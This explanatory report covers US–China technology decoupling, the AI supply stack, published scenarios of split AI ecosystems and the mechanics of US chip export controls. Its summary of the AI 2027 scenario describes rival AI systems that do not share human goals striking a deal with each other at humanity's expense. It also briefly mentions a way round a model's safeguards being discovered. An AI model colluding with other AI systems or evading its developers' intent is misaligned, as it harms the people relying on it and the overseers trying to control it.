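# US–China technology decoupling and the prospect of two separate AI ecosystems

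## What technology decoupling means and how scenarios use it

Technology decoupling is the deliberate reduction of technology trade, investment, research and supply links between the United States and China. American administrations have pursued it mainly through export controls, which are rules that ban the sale of listed goods, software or knowledge to certain destinations or users, or require a licence for it. They have also screened investments, refused visas and barred Chinese equipment. The Chinese government has responded with countermeasures, such as licence requirements on minerals, and with heavy spending on domestic substitutes. Artificial intelligence has been near the centre of the dispute since October 2022, when the US government stopped sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers.

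*U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, Jon Bateman's 2022 study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, distinguishes two senses of the word. The strong sense is a total technological divorce, which only a few radical voices favoured at the time. The weak sense is the marginal cutting of ties that was already under way. Below, “decoupling” has the weak sense, and “bifurcation” means the end state in which two AI ecosystems run on separate chips, software, models and standards. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in 2018 that the internet would probably bifurcate into a Chinese-led and an American-led one. In his foreword to Bateman's study, he judged that prediction already half true and complained that people in Washington agreed on “some” separation but couldn't tell him whether it meant 15 percent of the ties or 85.

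That vagueness hides a disagreement about who benefits from technology links. In Bateman's account of the American debate, restrictionists think that America loses what China gains from a technology link, and that China gains more. Cooperationists think most links benefit the United States too. Centrists, including Bateman, find the evidence mixed and would use a few narrow controls to gain time while the United States invests at home.

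Decoupling is also hard to measure. A 2025 guest post for the Internet Governance Project, by two doctoral students at the University of Manchester, divides it into falling collaboration (fewer joint research projects), falling dependence (fewer Chinese papers citing American ones, more local suppliers) and diverging technical paths. One can change without the others. For example, a Chinese firm that replaces a foreign component with a local copy becomes less dependent but stays on the same technical path.

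Technology decoupling is different from a trade war, though the same officials conduct both. A tariff makes a good more expensive, whereas an export control stops the buyer from getting it. In November 2026, the US–China trade truce held even as Washington cut a technology link. On 16 November, days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department extended its chip controls to processors that Chinese firms rent abroad. China's foreign ministry accused Washington of overstretching national security and promised "necessary measures", as NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit* reported. Yet on 24 November China extended the suspension of its own ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which a Chinese trade researcher described as continued goodwill in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use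 item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

"De-risking" is narrower still. European and then American officials adopted the word in 2023 to mean reducing dependence on a single supplier for the goods whose loss would hurt most, while leaving other trade alone. A cable maker that finds a second source of germanium is de-risking. Denying Nvidia's chips to Chinese laboratories does not count, because it holds the laboratories back without reducing the exposure of the government that imposes the restriction.

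### What one chatbot query needs

Every AI service depends on a set of other industries called the AI stack, which runs from raw materials through chips, cloud and models to applications. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, divides the stack into eight layers and compares China at each one with a bloc it calls the G7+, made up of the G7, the whole EU, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

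The supply chain begins with metals such as gallium and germanium. Gallium compounds go into phones' radio amplifiers and into lasers that pass data between servers. Germanium goes into the core of the glass fibre that carries a user's question to a data centre. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic materials, by Rhodium Group's count, and controls about 79% of germanium production. The volumes used are tiny, but one rack of AI processors can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary rack, so a shortage of germanium, a by-product of zinc, can delay a data centre even when its chips are finished.

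China also leads in electricity. Rhodium Group calculates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres filled with American hardware, more than twice the projected American capacity. But China may have to use its own hardware, and Huawei's flagship server system uses 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing. If that ratio lasts, 280 gigawatts of data centres using Huawei's system would provide about as much computing as 110 gigawatts using Nvidia's.

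The chips that compute the answer come from the G7+. Nvidia designs the processor in California and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. TSMC's most advanced production lines there (those finer than 7 nanometres) have more than eleven times the capacity of the 7-nanometre lines that Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC run in China. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked chips beside the processor, feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung hold roughly 85% of the market for this memory, and the American firm Micron holds the rest. American dominance in AI chips therefore depends on allies, and it would be much weaker if the United States had to produce every part at home.

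Cloud companies use the chips to build compute, the capacity to train and run AI models. Rhodium Group cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that the United States held 75% of the world's AI compute in April 2025 and China held 15%. The estimate is old given how fast companies are building data centres, but American firms outspent Chinese ones on data centres by ten to one over 2025, and that spending gives no reason to think the gap has closed.

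Rhodium Group calls the two sides level at the model layer, which is fair only if reach counts for as much as capability. Every model that has advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's capability index since 2023 is American, and Chinese models have trailed by three to fourteen months. China's strength is in open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them. Chinese developers accounted for 41% of 2025 downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for such models, against 31% for American ones. Download counts don't measure use, however, and many copies probably sit idle.

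The answer travels back over a mobile network whose equipment may come from either side, since Chinese vendors now match the G7+ in worldwide sales of radio gear. It appears on a phone that was quite likely assembled in China, which accounted for 47% of smartphone exports in 2023. The application itself is the hardest layer to assign to a country, and it can change its model far more easily than a data centre can change its chips. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, sends its engineers' routine requests to Chinese open-weight models by default and saves the frontier models for harder work.

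Neither country is technologically self-sufficient today, and Rhodium Group thinks China is the only single nation with a credible path to becoming so. The Manchester researchers found that the two countries also depend on each other in AI research. China relies on American work in basic techniques such as algorithms, while the United States relies on Chinese manufacturing in robotics.

### Chokepoints and weaponized interdependence

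Several of these layers contain a chokepoint, a supply that few producers control and buyers cannot quickly replace. For rare earths, the International Energy Agency puts the average lead time of a mine outside China at about eight years, according to Rhodium Group, though Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would have all the rare earths it needs in ten months.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), a much-cited article by two political scientists, explains how a commercial convenience becomes a means of coercion. Its argument starts with how networks grow. A newcomer tends to connect to the node that already has the most connections, because the service is most useful there. The biggest nodes become hubs, and eventually no single user can practically leave unless everyone else leaves at the same time.

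Their clearest case is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank, and it carried its first message in 1977. By 2016, about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were using it to send over 6.5 billion messages a year. The founders wanted cheaper transactions and weren't thinking about sanctions, but a government could use the system they built to monitor payments or cut off access.

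A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny an adversary the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require the state to have laws and agencies that can give orders to the hub's operator, as well as a hub on its territory. This explains a contrast in their evidence. The United States and its allies could do both with bank messages. On the internet, the United States collected information on a huge scale, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering American internet companies to cut other countries off.

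The theory fits advanced chips fairly well. A few firms supply the design software, lithography machines and leading-edge factories, and they are spread across several jurisdictions, so the United States must either persuade its allies or claim authority over foreign firms that use American technology. The theory fits minerals less well. Farrell and Newman exempt commodities that have many suppliers and need no network, and they give oil as an example of a market too diversified to control from one point. Gallium and germanium differ from oil because few producers refine them. China's hold over them is closer to the older, simpler kind of power that a seller has when its customers have no other supplier.

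Farrell and Newman argue that states build around a hub when they expect staying in the network to do them more harm than good. Each use of a chokepoint makes the target expect more harm from staying, and has the same effect on bystanders who fear they may be next. When Washington cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from its American suppliers in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips altogether, and Farrell and Newman warned that whole supply chains might unravel as a result.

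Eight years on, they look right about the direction, though the pace has been slow. According to Rhodium Group, sales by China's five largest makers of chip-manufacturing equipment have recently grown 36% a year, while the five largest foreign makers' sales in China have shrunk 3% a year. Foreign firms still hold about three quarters of the Chinese market. Lock-in discourages members from leaving a network for a long time before it gives way. Once a rival has left, the hub's owner can no longer use the network to pressure or monitor it.

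Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose view Farrell and Newman set out to correct, argued that dependence tends to become mutual and that states able to hurt each other hold back. The US–China truce offers some support for this. According to NDTV Profit, it rested on a tacit bargain in which Washington refrained from new technology restrictions and China kept exporting its minerals. But Washington then issued new restrictions, so mutual dependence has restrained China more visibly than the US. China's restraint may be temporary. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes Beijing as keeping its options for retaliation open while it waits to see how strictly the US enforces the rules.

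### Scenarios, and three reference states

Nobody can say how far decoupling will go, so analysts use scenarios. A scenario is a consistent story about one possible future. Unlike a forecaster, a scenario writer does not claim that the events are likely and may even think them improbable. But each step must be able to follow from the one before. For example, a scenario in which Chinese laboratories have no foreign chips and no domestic high-bandwidth memory, yet match the largest American training runs, is inconsistent unless it includes a breakthrough that closes the gap.

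Scenario writers usually vary one or two conditions and work out the consequences. The degree of decoupling is a useful condition to vary because governments choose it, can reverse it within months, and change much else by choosing it, including how much compute China has. Before the November 2026 rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected nearly a third of China's advanced compute at the end of 2027 to come from data centres rented abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. A writer could therefore subtract anything from zero, assuming no enforcement, up to about 40% of the Chinese total, assuming perfect enforcement. The true effect of strict rules would be smaller than 40% because Chinese firms would find some replacements, but the assumption about enforcement can easily change which country ends up ahead.

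Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, applies the method to current policy. It tests three paths. In the first, Washington bargains away its technology controls in deals with China, and in the second, it enforces them rigorously. The third is a middle path, which the analysts consider the most likely.

Published scenarios use different thresholds to separate degrees of decoupling. To make them comparable, the following sections use three reference states devised for this report.

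- **Managed interdependence:** controls apply to a narrow list of goods and buyers, and trade in technology is otherwise open.
- **Partial split:** advanced chips and closed models (those whose developers keep the parameters and sell access) stay on their own side of the line, while open-weight models and minerals still cross it.
- **Full split:** nothing crosses legally at any layer. Smuggling may continue.

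A stricter rule on rented chips would not change a partial split, but a lasting Chinese embargo on minerals would move it some way towards a full one. All three states assume two sides. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, challenged that assumption in a 2026 paper, arguing that rising defence budgets and the fear of relying on either power could produce a fragmented AI industry with many centres, though it called its own trajectories speculative. The assumption is still useful because most of the world's AI compute is in two countries. The situation in December 2026 most resembles a partial split. American rules keep the best chips from Chinese buyers, but Chinese open-weight models are spreading abroad, and gallium can still go legally to civilian buyers in the United States under a suspension that expires on 27 January 2027.

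## How published scenarios depict a divided AI world

Published scenarios attribute the division of the world's AI to different causes. In a 2021 scenario by American intelligence analysts, the split is one result of a general retreat from globalisation. Scenarios about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, tend to start from the race to build it. Those from two American AI companies focus mainly on compute and US policy on it. What could prevent the split depends on its cause. Chip policy, for example, can do little if countries are closing their borders because of concerns about jobs and disease.

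### Blocs that form with little help from AI

In March 2021, the US National Intelligence Council, part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, published *Global Trends 2040*, a long-range assessment for the American government. In the chapter *Scenarios for 2040*, the council asks how severe global problems will become, how states and other actors will engage with the world, and what states will prioritize. It uses the answers to develop five scenarios, two of which include a split.

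In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China both prosper while competing for leadership of what the council calls a bifurcated world. Their rivalry is the main influence on events, and global problems worsen only gradually. "Separate Silos" is a harsher scenario, in which the rivalry is less central because both governments are struggling with shocks too big for them to handle.

In ODNI's *Separate Silos*, the break comes by the early 2030s. Governments put up barriers after decades of job losses, heated trade disputes, and health and terrorist threats that cross borders. They separate their supply chains at extraordinary cost, though many economists had thought the chains too entangled for a real separation. Networks then divide as well. People rely more on digital commerce as the physical barriers rise, data breaches pile up, and countries that already have strong cyber controls,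 such as China and Iran, strengthen them. Governments that once campaigned for an open internet build closed networks. By 2040, only the United States and a few close allies keep even the semblance of an open internet.

The world splits into five main blocs, around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and India. The blocs are less exposed to supply shocks than the old global economy but less efficient. Consumer prices rise sharply, and innovation declines because countries can no longer attract foreign talent or work with foreign partners. Poor countries outside any bloc do worst. The larger militaries concentrate on internal security and avoid fighting each other directly, though small wars break out at the edges of the blocs and nuclear weapons spread.

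AI plays a small part in this scenario. Together with energy technology and 3D printing, it helps some countries make their bloc economically viable. If the council is right, better AI makes decoupling cheaper for countries that have it, and a government with good models and robots might cut links it would otherwise have kept.

The World Economic Forum, whose members are mostly large companies, published *Four Futures for the New Economy* in December 2025. Its scenarios look ahead only to 2030 and draw on the views of chief strategy officers and other experts. They are built on two variables, geopolitical stability and technology adoption, and the forces shaping them include rerouted supply chains and rules that diverge between jurisdictions. Because stability and adoption vary separately, the scenarios allow for a world where relations deteriorate while firms take up AI quickly. This usefully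 corrects the council's picture, in which separation and technical stagnation arrive together. But the Forum is looking for "no-regret" strategies, which would benefit a company in any of the four futures, and companies choosing such strategies have less need to know why the split happened.

Unlike the previous two sets, the scenarios from the African Futures and Innovation programme at the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) in South Africa consider the split from the position of a country that has to live between the blocs. ISS African Futures' *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer* describes the programme's four global scenarios, Sustainable World, Divided World, World@War and Growth World. The programme uses them to examine how each would affect Africa and, like the American council, treats division and war as separate futures. It is revising the scenarios and acknowledges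 a recurring complaint that futures work underestimates how fast AI moves.

### The race to AGI as the cause

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) present eight scenarios written for RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, which funded the work from gifts and its own income. They reviewed the literature, drafted the scenarios and revised them after 26 interviews, mainly with AI experts. The scenarios concern the long run and have no common end date. Pavel and colleagues chose them for the size of their effects and say that such outcomes are perhaps unlikely.

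The set has two axes. One is whether a single actor develops AGI or several do. The other is who gains from it.

| Who gains | Several developers | One developer |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| Its adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

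A world with two AI ecosystems has at least two builders, so it belongs in the middle column. The closest scenario is "Cold War 2", which a summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes as a world where decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to stop several AGI projects at once, which suggests that a single accident could alarm both sides even if their ecosystems were separate.

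Pavel and colleagues present centralisation as a crucial determinant of the outcome. The grid alone can't establish this, because every outcome appears under both headings. The argument therefore depends on the individual scenarios, and Pavel and colleagues invite readers to weigh the assumptions behind each one. They also concede that interviewing AI experts may have biased the set towards technical factors. The grid has no axis for chip supply or export controls, so the scenarios are more useful for thinking about who might hold AGI than about how two supply chains would separate.

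*AI 2027* is far more specific about hardware. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean in April 2025. The narrative runs from 2025 to superintelligence and then branches into two endings. The main variable is the speed of AI progress, which increases as AI systems take over AI research. The American laboratory is called OpenBrain. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, represents DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others, to avoid singling one out.

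In TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), China gathers all its new AI chips into one development zone in 2026. The zone has millions of processors, equal to about 10% of the world's AI-relevant compute, which is roughly what one leading American laboratory has. China centralises because the same chips, spread over half a dozen companies, would leave each of them far behind the American company OpenBrain, while together they can support one project of American size. In this story, the chip shortage changes how China organises its AI industry, and a country's total compute is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects share it.

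In *AI 2027*, the United States and China come to rely on separate hardware, but their AI models do not develop independently. Chinese spies steal the trained parameters of an advanced American model early in 2027, and DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, builds on them. In one ending, both countries keep racing, and their AI systems, neither of which shares human goals, make a deal with each other at humanity's expense. In the other, the Americans slow down and build a system that does what they intend, while China's system still does not do what its developers intend.

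In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, on the forum LessWrong, the critic SE Gyges objects that the story always makes Chinese AI "unaligned" and lets only American AI turn out well. A commenter, S.K., replies that nationality isn't the point, since a DeepCent with no American rivals would probably also automate its research and end up with a dangerous system. The reply is fair, but it omits that the story gives only the Americans enough of a lead to slow down. That lead comes largely from the compute shares fixed at the start, so a reader who doubts those shares also has reason to doubt the story's account of whose AI turns out well.

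In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, another forum scenario, China has invaded Taiwan and the fighting has destroyed TSMC's factories. The US and Chinese governments are each trying to build the world's largest chip foundry, which even optimists expect to take more than four years. OpenBrain still has the biggest cluster, but it can't train a model more than about ten times larger than its current ones. The scenario was written by an individual and has no particular authority, but it shows how much the race in *AI 2027* depends on chips continuing to leave Taiwan.

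### Compute, customers and two interested parties

OpenAI's scenarios are about markets. *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, by Sam Brannen of the company's Intelligence and Investigations team, appeared in OpenAI's newsletter, *The Prompt*, in 2026. It looks two years ahead and opens with the claim that only two countries can build AI at scale. A diagram, reproduced in DataFunTalk's *What OpenAI’s Analysis Reveals About the US‑China AI Race*, plots the scenarios by American computing capacity relative to China's and by how far American AI spreads among users.

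In "America's AI Century", the United States is strong on both. It clears its infrastructure bottlenecks and pulls ahead in models and in worldwide use. Brannen's "Global AI with Chinese Characteristics" imagines the United States weak on both, with relief from export controls, Chinese technical breakthroughs and an American slowdown giving China the lead in chips, models and adoption.

The mixed cases are closer to two coexisting ecosystems. In "The US Standard", American data-centre construction slows and China adds compute, but Chinese models lag and foreign customers stay with American firms because of trust and alliance ties. In "China's AI+ World", the United States keeps adding compute while China gains ground through price, customisation and the scale of deployment, until more and more countries prefer it as a partner. Brannen would judge which future is approaching by watching China's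 progress on compute, market shares by country and region, and adoption within the United States and China.

OpenAI, which rents and builds data centres on an enormous scale, has a stake in the answer. The set of scenarios lists power shortages and permitting delays among the main American risks. In an interview with Brunswick Review, a corporate-affairs magazine, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, argued that there is no compute without infrastructure and that the American lead depends on it. OpenAI's *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025) presented the company to Europeans as part of a democratic alternative to China's “autocratic version” of AI. This doesn't make the four scenarios wrong, but infrastructure makes up half the diagram, so the obvious American remedy is also the policy that OpenAI wants for its own business.

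The blog post that reprints Brannen's text adds a reply from what it calls a Chinese strategic perspective. The reply names no author or institution, so it can't be taken as expert or official Chinese opinion, but it reaches different conclusions about the same four futures. The writer first objects that OpenAI, by asking which future sustains American leadership, assumes that this leadership is desirable. The writer also expects chip restrictions to spur China to build a full stack within five to ten years, though whether controls slow or speed Chinese self-sufficiency is disputed. The reply argues that the "trust deficit" Brannen attributes to Chinese suppliers exists mostly in the West, and that buyers in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America care more about price, availability and a supplier's willingness to adapt the product.

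Unlike Brannen, the writer assigns probabilities to the scenarios: 40% for China's AI+ World, 25% for America's AI Century, 20% for Chinese leadership of the full stack and 15% for the US Standard. On OpenAI's axes, these give the United States a 65% chance of staying strong in compute but only a 40% chance of leading in adoption, so the writer disagrees with OpenAI mainly about adoption rather than compute. The writer expects a “differentiated duopoly”, in which the United States serves frontier research, large enterprises and Western allies, while China serves emerging markets and supplies AI built into devices.

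The reply gives no source for its claim that Chinese engineers repeatedly deliver 70% of the performance at 30% of the cost. It also credits China with a growing working-age population, which has in fact been shrinking for more than a decade. But its emphasis on deployment is close to official policy, which measures success by use. The State Council's 2025 "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach more than 70% penetration of the Chinese economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Rhodium Group considers these targets vague but revealing.

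Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, treats model intelligence as the most important front in the AI contest between the US and China because the company expects it to drive adoption and foreign sales as well. Its two scenarios differ on one variable, whether American policymakers close China's remaining routes to American chips and models. These routes are smuggling, data centres abroad, chipmaking tools and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy part of its ability.

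In the first scenario, they act and the compute gap widens. American models run 12 to 24 months ahead, so a capability that American laboratories release in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030. Chinese firms compete in few foreign markets beyond a small group of autocracies. The American lead deters aggression, attracts allies and talent, and gives Washington leverage over Beijing.

In the second scenario they don't act, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces, and its hackers get further into American infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world with older Chinese chips. China can spare these because it meets demand at home with American chips that it buys under licence, smuggles in or rents abroad. If Anthropic is right, looser controls would divide AI more completely into two ecosystems,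 each with its own foreign customers, while strict controls would produce one global ecosystem and a small rival.

Anthropic is an interested party too. It sells closed models, it says Chinese laboratories use thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy them, and it asks Congress to make clear that the practice is illegal. A China held to the first scenario would be a much weaker competitor. The company also has reasons unrelated to revenue, among them a belief that neck-and-neck competition would push laboratories to skip safety work. (Its related claim that an American lead helps safety talks with China is another contested matter.)

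Anthropic's two scenarios cover only the cases in which policy works as it hopes, with a large American lead if Washington tightens policy and a small one if it doesn't. They leave out the cases where Washington tightens everything and China catches up anyway, or where Washington relaxes and American firms stay well ahead. Anthropic does give reasons to doubt the first of these omitted cases. It cites an analysis that put Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and it argues that better algorithms can't make up for missing chips because finding those algorithms also takes compute. But a set of scenarios is partly meant to test what happens if such arguments are wrong.

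Rhodium Group's August 2026 study disputes the premise of Anthropic's paper without naming it. It says Washington showed hubris in believing that chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier models would let America "lock in" its advantage, a phrase Anthropic also uses for the 12-to-24-month lead. Rhodium Group expected China to have a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos within months. It also pointed to Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, which Anthropic shut off for all users under export controls just after launch, when a way round its safeguards was discovered. Companies and middle powers took this as evidence that someone in America could cut off their AI, and open-weight models became more attractive because nobody can revoke them. This reaction counts against a scenario in which America tightens its control while foreign adoption of American AI soars.

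Rhodium Group's exercise reaches to 2035 and contrasts a "winning" future with a "game over" one. Its projections differ in whether the allied economies of the G7+ bloc stay closely aligned or fragment. Rhodium Group considers it decisive whether those economies agree on trusted network standards that restrict Chinese connected devices. If they do, China may be left with factories that have lost their best markets; otherwise, it is well placed to become the default supplier of robots, sensors and wireless networks to manufacturing countries in the Global South. The exercise reflects American interests as plainly as the company papers do, since "winning" means winning for the United States and its partners. But it focuses on a different variable, so a government could follow all of Anthropic's recommendations on chips and still lose the part of the contest that Rhodium Group cares about most.

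### A simulation of the 2022 chip controls

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tried to let the blocs form by themselves. In *GPS-BENCH*, language models played thirteen actors affected by the American chip controls of October 2022. The actors included both governments, Nvidia and the American laboratories, the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and Huawei, Chinese laboratories and the Chinese public. They also included what the researchers call swing states, which were the toolmakers of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, plus TSMC, the EU, India and Taiwan. Each actor received a file with its documented record, aims and red lines. Both models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, were Chinese.

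The actors first argued over ten rounds, in which each could message any other and then revise its position. They rarely changed their positions, doing so in 1 of 370 opportunities with DeepSeek's model and 13 of 390 with Qwen's. Positions followed interests more than nationality. American political actors wanted to expand the controls, while chipmakers and laboratories on both sides, the toolmakers, TSMC, the EU and India wanted to adjust them. China's government preferred to leave the controls unchanged because they justified its drive for self-reliance, and Taiwan preferred the same because they kept its factories indispensable.

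Le and colleagues then let the actors propose joint projects, which partners could accept, counter or reject. Over six rounds the actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. The Western side agreed on projects such as a factory in Arizona closed to China and a packaging line shared with Taiwan. The Chinese side set up a $50 billion chip fund, a $20 billion fund for AI processors and a joint programme of open models. The swing states sided with the West. Firms on opposite sides had wanted the same policy just before this, but they committed their money on their own side.

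In a final run, the researchers told every actor to include a rival in its proposals, and 37 of 72 coalitions then included actors from both sides. The deals covered a class of weaker chips that both sides would verify and trade freely, joint research on older chip generations, compute in exchange for safety commitments, and market access in return for an end to retaliation. No actor offered the most advanced technology. These deals resemble managed interdependence.

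Changing one instruction moved the share of cross-bloc deals from zero to about half. Le and colleagues rightly conclude that the instruction caused the contrast and that the models keep to the bloc line by default. The 77 coalitions should not be treated as 77 observations of how states behave, because they come from two models that share a great deal of training text, much of it reporting on the actual split. Both models learned from material up to about 2024, two years after the controls took effect, so when a simulated actor funds a factory in Arizona, the model may be reproducing a real event from its training text. An older model with a 2021 cutoff still recovered four out of six later facts when the researchers tested it.

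The simulation is also partly circular, because each actor's file drew in part on published scenarios, *AI 2027* and the same team's later *AI 2040*. Le and colleagues gave this material a low weight, but anyone who cites the simulation in support of *AI 2027* would be counting some of the same evidence twice.

The benchmark's scores give little reason to trust separate agents over a simpler method. When judging whether a policy helps or harms each party, a single model that considered all the parties together scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. Separate agents scored 0.65, or 0.70 after three rounds of conversation. The files also come from public records, which contain little about private negotiation, where a real bargain between Washington and Beijing would start. The simulation is more useful as a source of hypotheses, the most interesting of which is probably that firms on both sides can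 agree about a policy and still invest in rival supply chains.

### What the sets assume

The table lists the main assumptions of each set of scenarios. "Not a driver" means that the factor does not distinguish the scenarios in that set from one another, though it may come up in them.

| Set and horizon | Chips | Models | Standards | Visibility | War |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODNI, Separate Silos, 2040 | Supply chains move inside blocs | AI helps blocs manage with less trade | Closed networks behind firewalls | Information stays inside each bloc | Large militaries avoid direct war; smaller wars and nuclear weapons spread |
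| Pavel and colleagues, no common date | Not a driver | One AGI developer or several | Shared governance possible with several developers | Not a driver | Not a driver |
| AI 2027, to 2027 and beyond | China pools about 10% of world compute | Both sides near superintelligence; China steals American weights | Not a driver | Espionage reveals much | Both sides threaten it and avoid it |
| World Economic Forum, 2030 | Firms reconfigure supply chains | Speed of adoption varies | Rules fragment | Not a driver | Geopolitical stability varies |
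| OpenAI, about 2028 | Relative compute varies | Chinese models lag, catch up or lead | Trust and alliances steer buyers | Not a driver | Absent |
| Chinese reply in *AI Global Scenario-Planning*, to 2035–2040 | Self-sufficiency in 5–10 years | Cheap models, widely deployed | Each side serves its own markets | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, 2028 | Controls tighten or leak | China 12–24 months behind, or only a few | The leader sets the norms | Treats the lead as measurable | American lead deters it |
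| Rhodium Group, 2035 | Controls cap Chinese compute | Chinese open models near the frontier | Trusted network standards decide market access | Not a driver | Not a driver; fears supply cut-offs |

The visibility column has the fewest entries. Anthropic describes leads in months, though it admits that today's estimates are uncertain, and most of the other sets describe the contest from an omniscient viewpoint. The governments in these scenarios wouldn't have that view. If Beijing can't tell whether it is six months behind or twenty-four, it can't react to the difference, and Washington can't safely use its lead to slow down if it doesn't know how large the lead is. *AI 2027* is the exception because highly successful spying provides this information.

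Most scenario sets also implicitly assume that Taiwan's factories keep running. Anthropic counts TSMC among the sources of the democratic lead but does not discuss what would happen to that lead if the factories stopped. The omission may be reasonable over a two-year horizon, but it means that the compute figures in these papers assume peacetime.

The company papers give little space to retaliation. Neither includes a Chinese embargo on minerals, even in the scenario where the United States closes every route to its chips at once. Rhodium Group does include one, and regards a credible deterrent against such an embargo and production and demand outside China as the two foundations of a secure AI future.

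The scenarios tend to vary American policy but keep China's strategy fixed. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Foreign Affairs essay reposted on the site Kritik Bakış, Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write that tightening or loosening export controls changes how hard it is for China to catch up. Whether China races at all, they argue, depends partly on how its leaders judge that difficulty and the pace of AI progress. The same control could therefore persuade Beijing to hold back or to spend more. For this reason they advise planning for several futures, and a set of scenarios with only one Chinese response to each American policy can't cover them.

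## How US chip controls work and where they leak

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the American chip controls under the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Most leaks come from sellers who don't know, or don't ask, who the recipient is and what they will do with the item.

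### The legal machinery

The bureau's Commerce Control List gives each sensitive item a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and computers containing them under 4A090, and anyone shipping either to China needs a licence. The regulations also set how officials review applications. Officials refuse almost everything under a presumption of denial, weigh each sale under case-by-case review, and normally agree under a presumption of approval. Washington can therefore allow or block sales by changing an item's review policy, without changing the list.

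Suppliers need a licence to sell companies named on the Entity List goods that unlisted companies could buy freely. In December 2024 the bureau added 140 names, mostly Chinese but some Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. A listed company can get round the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. In 2025 the bureau wrote a rule that also covered companies at least half owned by a listed one, but *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it for a year as part of the trade truce. The bureau has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026).

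TSMC makes most AI chips in Taiwan, so US export controls rely on two rules that cover foreign-made products. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains that, under the simpler rule, a foreign product is covered if at least 25% of it is US content (10% for some sanctioned destinations). The second, the foreign direct product rule, can cover a product with no US content. It applies to products made directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment was itself made with them. A Taiwanese foundry that uses this equipment therefore needs US permission to ship a processor that fits the 3A090 description to a restricted destination.

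The rule is wider still for sixteen companies marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. A foreign maker of listed chipmaking equipment may need a licence if it knows that one of these companies will build the equipment into its own products or is involved in the transaction in any way, even as a go-between.

Chipmaking tools have their own controls because a country that can't buy chips may try to make them. The first tool controls date from October 2022. A separate rule, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised them a year later. In December 2024 the bureau added a direct product rule for tools and removed the minimum-content test for some of them. Under that test, a $10 million foreign machine with $100,000 of American parts would have been exempt, because the parts made up only 1% of its value and the threshold was 25%. Where the test no longer applies, a single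 American chip in the machine can be enough to bring it under US controls.

The December 2024 package also added export controls on high-bandwidth memory, classified as 3A090.c, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. South Korean firms make most of this memory, so the control relies heavily on the direct product rule.

### Total processing performance

To separate chips that need a licence from chips that don't, the bureau uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, times the bit length of the numbers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) sets out. One multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the formula comes to this:

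**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation**

Bit length matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit numbers. Either way the result is 15,832. (Nvidia's data sheet advertises double the speed by using a shortcut that skips zeros, which doesn't count towards TPP.)

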